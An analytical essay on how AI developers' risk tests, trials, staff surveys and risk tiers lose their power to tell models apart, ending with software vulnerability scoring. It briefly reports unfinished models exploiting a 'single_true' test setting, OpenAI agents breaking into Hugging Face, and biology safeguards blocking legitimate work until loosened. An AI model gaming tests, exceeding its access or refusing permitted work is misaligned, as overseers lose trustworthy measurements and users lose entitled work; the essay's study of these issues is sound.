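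OpenAI has also had to replace its AI research tests. One was close to saturation, and another contained problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. The second fault is easy to miss because the scores seem to leave room for improvement. If a tenth of the questions are unsolvable, a perfect model scores only 90%. OpenAI's newer tests include real bugs from its own research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's threshold for High, so OpenAI still has a test that its best model fails.

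According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" in August, but with "noticeably less conviction" because its best task-based tests had saturated. In February, it had used both "low" and "very low" for this risk.

### What developers use instead

The most obvious replacement is a harder test. For the more serious biological threshold, which concerns helping experts create new threats, OpenAI has retired two tests and added three. All three require a model to predict unpublished measurements from laboratory experiments, so the answers can't have leaked. Astra failed all of them. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a human protein, against a pass mark of 0.60.

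These failures restore the rule-out argument, but the argument is only as good as the pass marks, which OpenAI admits are difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The usual way to calibrate such a mark would be to check how often models above it have led to harm, but there are no cases to check. The new tests for GPT-6.2 Astra are even less settled. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using only 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for that test, so no score on it could have changed a decision.

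The two retired tests show how easily a test can measure something other than the skill it was meant to measure. In one, a model had to pick the single protein out of five that would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred that there was only one from a setting name in the test software that contained "single_true". In the other, a separate AI model graded the answers, so OpenAI could not be sure whether a higher score would mean better biology or that the model had learned to copy the grader's mistakes.

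#### Controlled trials

A controlled trial gives more relevant evidence because it measures how much a model actually helps people. Anthropic's trial gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

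The model's measured ratio was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the trial was too imprecise to establish which side of the threshold the model was on. Anthropic reported the 63% as plus or minus 13 points, so even if the 25% was exactly right, the ratio could be anything from 2.0 to 3.0. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

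A second trial had a much clearer result. PhD-level experts used a model to work out the steps of a difficult virology task. Their answers contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had set 1.8 as the minimum for ruling out the higher danger level.

Participants in both trials only had to write something, and a plan that is good on paper may fail in a laboratory. The trial that required laboratory work came closer to the real task, and it found that mid-2025 models gave no significant help. But stronger models come out before such a trial ends, so this finding is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

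Shorter trials also go out of date if nobody repeats them. Anthropic ran its weapon-planning trial on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but did not repeat it for Opus 4.6. The February 2026 Risk Report therefore relied on a result from a model nine months older than the one it was assessing. This mattered little because Opus 4.6 already had the stricter safeguards, but a developer couldn't use such an old result to argue that a new model is safe.

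#### Expert exercises

Experts can also question a model for a few days and give an opinion. They can follow up on suspicious answers, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow, and they can think of new questions when a model gets better.

Anthropic had experts spend two days discussing the design of new biological threats with Opus 4.6. They mostly agreed that it made research faster and broader, but also found that it invented citations, was overconfident and could not consistently produce new ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to see what they could draw out of a version without safeguards. The scientists concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

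Two experts are a very small panel, and OpenAI had asked them to use short, open-ended prompts, as a person without specialist knowledge might. Their verdict doesn't show how the model would perform for an expert trying to get the most out of it. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the specific findings, which it judged could be dangerous to publish, but the public therefore has only a two-sentence verdict and can't examine the evidence behind it.

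#### A survey of 16 employees

Because its research tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to assess Opus 4.6. It asked 16 technical employees whether there was a more than 50% chance that the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. The Risk Report states that none of them thought so. They thought the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities.

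The same employees estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done. The policy's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress. If that had meant researchers' productivity, the median answer would have put Opus 4.6 right at the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall progress of AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Progress may not double when productivity does, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

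A staff survey is quick, and its respondents use the model all day for the work in question. But 16 people is a small sample, and they work for the company whose product they are judging. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that Anthropic could no longer use its rule-out method for autonomous research and went ahead based on a staff survey, though he adds that every other developer's system is worse.

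### METR's review of the survey

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published a review of this part of the Risk Report in May 2026. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this.

Most of the objections in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concern the survey. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result couldn't support the words "very low". This is another case of label saturation. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

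The result wasn't unanimous at first. Five of the 16 gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure. But because Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied danger, the follow-up could only reduce the number of such answers. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

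The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, given how developers in its own controlled trials had estimated AI's effect on their work.

Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automated research in other fields, but gave no argument that AI research would be automated first. Second, it asked only about full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the overall direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. A model could therefore fall below Anthropic's threshold and still cause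 much of the harm the threshold was meant to prevent.

METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Test results like METR's could in principle be ready before a release, but the evidence from public use exists only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it can't help anyone decide whether to release the next one.

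As far as METR's documents show, Anthropic responded by correcting the wording. METR expected the company to state that one respondent had never answered and that the question assumed only "modest" improvements in tools, and it issued an updated review without those two objections. METR kept its objections to the survey's design and to the argument as a whole. Anthropic had shared the survey questions and other unpublished material, which METR said provided meaningful additional evidence of lower risk. Anthropic also had the power to veto publication of the review but didn't use it. METR reviewed the corresponding part of the August report in November.

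Few outsiders see a survey's questions, so most have to rely on what developers put in their model reports. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe these reports as a way to see how companies run their tests. Someone who read only the Risk Report would not have learned that "unlikely" covered everything from zero to 50%.

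### Which result would change the conclusion?

A broader criticism is that companies don't say what result would change their minds. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report concedes objections without changing its conclusions.

Anthropic set numerical thresholds for its biology trials, and OpenAI publishes pass marks for most of its tests, but developers have not treated these thresholds as decisive. Claude Opus 4 scored below the threshold in the weapon-planning trial, but Anthropic still applied the stricter safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above the pass mark on the research suite, but Anthropic concluded that it was not close to the dangerous level. Both decisions may well have been correct, but the first erred towards caution and the second relied on a survey whose most reassuring option was "less than 50%".

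The criticism is strongest for automated research. Anthropic wrote that if it became less confident about the limits of Opus 4.6 "for any reason", its Risk Reports would need to be more comprehensive. It did not say what such a reason might be or how many of the 16 employees would have had to say yes. A stated number would have been somewhat arbitrary, like the pass mark of 0.6, but outsiders could have checked it.

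Anthropic has since moved further from thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on them and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. An overall assessment can combine evidence from the trials, the experts and the survey, which makes sense when no single test is decisive. But it also makes it harder for anyone outside the company to use a result to dispute its conclusion.

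## Company risk levels once every new flagship reaches them

After weighing test results, expert opinions and surveys, a developer usually assigns the model a risk label that determines which safeguards it needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such labels, High and Critical. The company applies them separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself).

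In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists two ways a model can become Critical. It can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks from them without human intervention, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

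### What OpenAI's labels separated

| Release | Rating that was new | What the new rating separated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High for biology | This product from every earlier OpenAI release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High for cybersecurity | This model from every earlier one |
| GPT-5.4, early 2026 | None (High for cybersecurity again) | Nothing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July 2026 | None | Nothing, since all three had the same ratings |
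| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity | Astra from every earlier model, and from GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | High for self-improvement (Astra only) | GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6.2 Sol |

The first model to receive a given risk level stood out from earlier models, but cheaper models reached the same level within months. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). By July 9, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, had the same rating. The Critical rating spread even faster. GPT-6 Sol was still rated High on September 22, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, came out rated Critical eight weeks later.

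The three ratings have saturated to different degrees. All eight models in the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 families are High for biology, so that rating does not distinguish between them and its entropy is zero. The cybersecurity rating splits them into five High and three Critical, which gives 0.95 bits, close to the maximum for two groups. Only one of the eight is High for self-improvement, which gives 0.54 bits.

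The risk labels are even less useful for choosing between the two newest models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, so they differ only in their self-improvement rating. If cheaper models catch up in self-improvement as they did in cybersecurity, that difference will disappear too.

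When the Critical rating was new, it marked a real difference in ability. OpenAI said it kept the GPT-5.6 family at High because even Sol and Terra, which could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, couldn't carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, and rated it Critical. It built working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools, according to company figures in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

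GPT-6 Cyber has the same cybersecurity rating as the ordinary Astra, even though OpenAI initially offered it only to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so it can reflect the difference only by restricting who may use the model. Those restrictions may be enough protection, but someone who reads only the ratings can't tell a model the public can use from one OpenAI considers too risky for general access.

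### Anthropic's safeguards and thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy first used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to label packages of safeguards. A model needed the next package when it crossed a capability threshold. The version effective May 14, 2025 still placed every Anthropic model at ASL-2. Later that month, the company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, which distinguished it from all earlier Claude models.

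ASL-3 mainly protects against people with "relatively modest resources and expertise" who want to use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Other safeguards control who may bypass the classifiers and make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it expected to specify them better once it knew more about the models that would need them.

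Anthropic changed that plan in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy lists capability thresholds, with Anthropic's own plan and its industry recommendation for each. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The table summarises them as they appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

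| | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who would use the model | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model would contribute | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | A substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
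| Anthropic's own plan | ASL-3 protections or better | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use |
| Recommendation for the industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with much stronger security |

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it was acting as though its models had crossed CB-1, according to Webull, but it did not think they had crossed CB-2. In November, it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. Its strongest models are therefore all between the two thresholds, so neither threshold helps to rank them, though CB-1 still separates them from much weaker models.

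Crossing CB-2 would also change less than its description suggests. Anthropic promises to cover more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. The bigger step up in security, to roughly the fourth level on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, appears only as a suggestion in the column for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists at least ASL-3 protections for both weapons thresholds among the things Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do. A future model could therefore have a different label from today's models without much stronger protection against theft.

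### When a company can't rule a threshold out

Anthropic wrote in February that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't establish whether they had crossed it.

A model is in the zone of ambiguity when its developer can show neither that it is below a threshold nor that it is above it. Anthropic applies the safeguards to such a model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI does the same when it "treats" a model as High. It noted that further laboratory studies could still change its biology rating for Astra. Such a rating is a precautionary classification, in which the developer decides on safeguards before it knows whether they are necessary.

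A made-up example shows why this is usually sensible. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 units of harm, and safeguards that prevent all of it cost one unit. The safeguards are then worth their cost whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 50, or 2%. A developer following this rule would give the same label to a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous and one with a 90% chance.

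Precaution therefore improves the gate decision but makes the label less useful for ranking. It also makes labels saturate sooner, because a danger becomes impossible to rule out well before models actually pose it. Saturation comes earlier as the ratio of potential harm to the cost of safeguards rises, and for catastrophic risks that ratio could be far higher than 50.

Safeguards can also block too much legitimate work. For that reason, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company still barred work that can serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. Its Risk Report that month treated the models as having crossed CB-1, so it had not loosened the safeguards because it judged the models less dangerous. A developer can evidently correct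 excessive caution by making its safeguards more precise, without changing the risk label.

Precaution works less well for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to show other companies and governments, which might then require the same safeguards. In practice, its uncertainty was enough to justify its own precautions but made "a weak external case" for action. A sceptical government learns very little when a company says it can't exclude a danger, especially if the company says so about every new model.

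Anthropic also rewrote the policy because it thought the political climate had turned against regulation and because one company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. RAND had described its fifth level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 with weaker safeguards that were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the levels' purpose. That decision was more honest, but it also meant that the levels which might have separated later models never came into use.

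### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI passed through the zone of ambiguity with Astra in less than a month. Tests over a few days in early August 2026 showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and announced this the next day.

Before there was a final verdict, OpenAI isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*).

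On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The evidence included expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system. Anthropic's uncertainty about biology has lasted much longer. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and fifteen months later it was still only acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons. OpenAI could resolve its question faster because hacking tests can closely resemble real hacking.

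The final rating still took some judgement. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert-led assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires that a model work "without human intervention", while OpenAI's announcement said that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition. A company that wanted to avoid the higher rating could have argued that Astra fell short. OpenAI chose the rating that required more safeguards, so the vague wording did no harm in this case.

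It is hard to say how much the rating alone slowed Astra. OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. Both the break-in and the rating were reasons to tighten isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI hasn't separated their effects. But OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections, and a rating that prompts such a delay has served its main purpose.

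OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating. The rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, so it doesn't measure improvements in the safeguards themselves. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on a separate judgement that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For example, in tests where attackers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

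### New tiers and reports on remaining risk

When every flagship has reached a risk level, a company can add a higher one to distinguish between them. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split its AI research threshold into two, one higher than the other. OpenAI's framework already included a Critical level, so the company could use it to distinguish Astra from other models as soon as it had the evidence.

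A new tier distinguishes between models again only until new models reach it. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in cybersecurity about seven months after its first High one. A company that adds tiers at the top must also define dangers that nobody has seen yet, which is why Anthropic ended up with levels it couldn't specify. Tiers are most useful when each one requires a different safeguard. If two tiers require the same protection, the extra label may help outsiders follow progress, but it doesn't change how the company handles the model.

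In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version also includes alert thresholds below these levels, so a model can trigger an alert without Google DeepMind having to say that it has reached the level. This separates models that are close to a Critical Capability Level from those that have crossed it, whereas OpenAI's phrase "treating as High" can cover both. However, the alert is easier to trigger, so after a general rise in capability it will stop distinguishing between flagships before the Critical Capability Levels do.

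Another fix is to report the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report has to describe the model's capabilities and the protections in place, estimate the remaining risk in absolute terms, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Two models past the same threshold could receive different verdicts if one has better safeguards, and a model's verdict can change while its capabilities stay the same.

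According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the classifiers against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A list of model ratings could not have revealed this gap, and a reader who knew only that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 would have assumed that the classifiers were on. The gap affected contractors, not the general public, so it is limited evidence about the risk from ordinary users.

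Remaining risk is harder to measure than capability because it depends on how well the safeguards work and who might try to defeat them. Anthropic also rates this risk in words such as "low" and "very low", which can saturate too. In August, the company chose a more cautious rating than "very low" for one risk, even though it thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low". Webull attributes the change partly to uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The new rating therefore reflected lower confidence, but readers who saw only the rating might have thought Anthropic had found a greater danger.

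Outside reviewers could check such judgements, but the policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. Anthropic has piloted reviews that the policy didn't require, including METR's. Without external review, a Risk Report contains much more information than a label but still depends on the developer's assessment of itself.

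### Do the thresholds move as models approach them?

Because the companies write their own thresholds, critics suspect them of changing the wording whenever a model comes too close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the numbers rise and "then Anthropic decides if this crosses a new threshold". He adds that most of the decisions are good and agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2. But he again objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have counted as crossing it.

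The rewording of CB-2, which took effect on May 26, 2026, is the best test of the suspicion. The earlier version focused on whether a model could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new criterion is whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification and said its purpose was to track the relevant threat more closely.

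On its face, the change made the threshold harder to cross, because a model can help a team considerably without replacing its best expert. The November trial of Mythos 5.2 illustrates the difference. Expert teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

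These results look like substantial assistance to an expert team, but not a replacement for a leading specialist. No team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. The old wording would have made it harder for Anthropic to say that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. Anthropic could still have said so, because saving time on a harmless scenario doesn't prove that a model can help make a weapon.

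The rewording came more than five months before Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic can't have written it in response to this trial. The threshold also hasn't moved only upwards. The 2025 version concerned help for moderately resourced state programmes. The later wording about expert-backed teams was probably easier to meet, because a model needs to know less to help a smaller team than to help a state's weapons scientists. Anthropic then made the threshold stricter in May 2026.

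A 2025 change to the safeguards supports the suspicion better. On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it activated ASL-3 the same month, so the company reduced the standard's requirements just before it had to meet them. What Anthropic published doesn't show whether it could have met the old standard.

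OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence to the contrary. The company used the same definition of Critical on August 7 and September 1, and applied it to its own flagship even though this meant delays and restrictions. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first publicly released model that OpenAI rated High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes OpenAI, praised it for admitting this "rather than dodging".

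The companies' main defence is that they wrote the early definitions before they knew how to test for them, and the record supports this. Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 compliance review, the company found that it had no reliable way to predict the effects of such an increase. It had relied on rough estimates, and it changed the policy to reflect this. Keeping the original rule would not have made the models safer, because nobody could follow it.

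The new version of CB-2 is also more specific, which should make it easier to apply. It defines the type of team and roughly how many specialists count as a small number, and it compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date guards against the threshold shifting as models improve. If the comparison were with a team using last year's model, each new model might seem to add only a little, and a long series of small improvements could remove the need for a specialist without any one model crossing the threshold.

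The defence shows why Anthropic had to change the wording, but not why the new test should be replacement rather than assistance. Replacement might well be the right test, since a shortage of experts could be what currently prevents such an attack. But a model that let several ordinary scientists do most of an expert's work could be dangerous too. Anthropic could answer much of the suspicion by rating its current model under both wordings whenever it changes a threshold. If the ratings matched, the change would be a clarification in practice. If they differed, readers would know that the new wording had affected the rating and could judge the reasons for it.

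### A shared level as a minimum standard

A risk level can still trigger safeguards when every new flagship reaches it. It may even work better as a minimum standard, because the developer can build the safeguards in from the start without arguing about each model.

ASL-3 has partly worked like this. Anthropic says the requirement pushed it to develop better classifiers, the standard proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. Its current policy is to maintain or improve these protections, so it can't drop them just because the label has become routine. This is Anthropic's own account of its success, but outsiders can at least see the spread of classifiers to other companies.

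Companies can also vary safeguards above a shared minimum without a new risk label. OpenAI gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same ratings but adapted the safeguards to what each model could do. It also tightened the limits on high-risk requests for the GPT-6.2 models after tests showed that they were easier to trick than their predecessor.

However, the standard can become inadequate if models keep improving after they reach the level. ASL-3 was meant to protect against attackers with modest resources, and a stronger model is worth more to well-funded, highly skilled attackers. A developer that uses a level as a minimum therefore has to check whether the safeguards still suit the strongest model at that level, and the level doesn't show when a check is needed.

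When a model is the first to cross a threshold, the company has to put new safeguards in place, so it automatically checks what protection the model needs. OpenAI began this check for Astra in August, as soon as it found that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out in November with the same cybersecurity rating, and later models will presumably have it too. Since OpenAI has no higher cybersecurity level, the rating won't change for a model that needs much stronger protection than Astra, and the model will get that protection only if someone at the company notices the need.

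## Software vulnerability scores after AI made flaws cheap to find

Software security teams have worked with crowded risk levels for much longer than AI companies have. Most publicly known flaws get an entry in a shared register called CVE and a severity score out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, more than half of published flaws score 7 or higher, which CVSS rates as high or critical. Security teams have therefore long needed other ways to decide what to fix first. In 2026, AI tools helped more than double the number of published flaws, which strained those methods too.

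### How CVSS rates a flaw

A CVSS base score is a number from 0 to 10, with one decimal place, calculated by a fixed formula from facts about a flaw. Some of these facts concern how hard an attack is, including whether the attacker can work over a network, how complicated the attack is, whether it requires an account on the system, and whether another person has to do something first. The others concern how much data a successful attacker could read or alter and whether they could make the system unavailable. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical.

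vuln.today's *PHP CVE-2026-6249* (2026) breaks down the score of one flaw, in a program for managing websites. An attacker can reach it over the network, the attack is simple, and nobody else has to act. The possible damage is high in every respect. The attacker does need an ordinary account, though, and the flaw scores 8.7, just short of critical.

Because the formula has few inputs, many flaws get exactly the same score. In version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw with the worst rating on every input scores 9.8, or 10 if the damage can spread beyond the faulty component. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, examined 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 and found 3,743 tied at 9.8, almost one in ten.

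Roughly half of flaws score 7 or higher, so a rule of fixing every flaw in that range is of little use to a team that has time to fix only one in twenty.

### Why severity is not a probability of attack

A CVSS base score rates how bad an attack would be and how easy it looks in theory, but not whether anyone is likely to carry one out. In *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (2026), the consultant Carl Heaton compared 400,837 public flaws with a list of those that attackers are known to have exploited in real attacks. Of the 54,012 flaws with critical scores, only 626, or 1.2%, showed any evidence of exploitation.

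A team that fixed only flaws scoring 7 or higher would also have missed some that were exploited. Of the 1,733 exploited flaws, 188, or about one in nine, scored below 7. The share was probably higher when the flaws were published, because Heaton used current CVSS scores, and scores tend to rise after publication.

CVSS severity scores help a little in distinguishing flaws that attackers will use from those they won't. About 0.4% of all the flaws in the analysis were exploited, and a critical flaw was nearly three times as likely to be exploited as an average one. But the scores would be wildly miscalibrated if read as probabilities, since a reader could easily take 9.8 out of 10 for near certainty.

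### Three ways to choose among severe flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, using a machine-learning model trained on past exploitation. FIRST, the association of security response teams behind CVSS, publishes new EPSS scores every day. A score can change when somebody releases exploit code or attackers become more active (*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, 2026). EPSS has far fewer ties than CVSS. When Martinuz and Ceravolo cut off EPSS rankings at various points, at most 19 flaws shared the score at the cutoff.

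A team can also start with flaws that attackers have already used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has listed these publicly since November 2021 in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), staff update the catalogue by hand, usually on US working days, so a flaw that comes to light at a weekend can take two or three days to appear. An entry is much better evidence than a prediction, but CISA normally adds one only after someone has been attacked.

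Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score. The user answers questions such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they would gain partial or total control, whether they can reach the system, and how a failure would affect safety or the organisation's work. The same flaw can be urgent in a hospital and unimportant on a hobbyist's website. CISA includes some of these answers in public flaw records. One record, in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, covers a flaw in a WordPress theme that would give an attacker total control, but CISA had found no exploitation and had judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack.

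In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that uses similar questions to set deadlines for US federal agencies to fix flaws. Agencies must consider whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The directive lets agencies wait when the risk is lower. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, has made matching rules mandatory by December 7.

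Four questions with two answers each allow only 16 combinations, far fewer than the 101 possible CVSS scores. The questions can still be more useful for triage because two of them cover whether the owner has exposed the system and whether attackers are using the flaw, which a CVSS base score leaves out.

A team's choice of scoring method matters. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes how Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems, including CVSS, EPSS and SSVC, on 600 Microsoft flaws. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Teams can also combine methods. Anthropic's security guide of April 2026 recommends patching the list of exploited flaws first, then adds, "Use EPSS to prioritize the rest" (quoted by Roytman in *Predict, Don't Enumerate*).

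### Fixing everything above a cut-off, or ranking by EPSS

Two figures describe how well a rule works. Effort is the share of all flaws that a team following the rule would fix, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team would fix. If a team picked flaws at random, coverage would equal effort, so coverage divided by effort shows how many times better than chance a rule is.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Times better than chance |
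|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | more than 50% | 82% | less than 1.7 |
| CVSS 9 or higher | 14.4% | 40.4% | 2.8 |
| A CVSS rule from an early EPSS comparison | 25.3% | about 51% | 2.0 |
| EPSS version 2, 0.149 or higher | 4.7% | 50.9% | 10.8 |
| Top 5% by CVSS, flaws from 2025 | 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Top 5% by EPSS, flaws from 2025 | 5% | 40% | 8.0 |
| Top 5% by CVSS, flaws from early 2026 | 5% | 36.4% | 7.3 |
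| Top 5% by EPSS, flaws from early 2026 | 5% | 27.3% | 5.5 |

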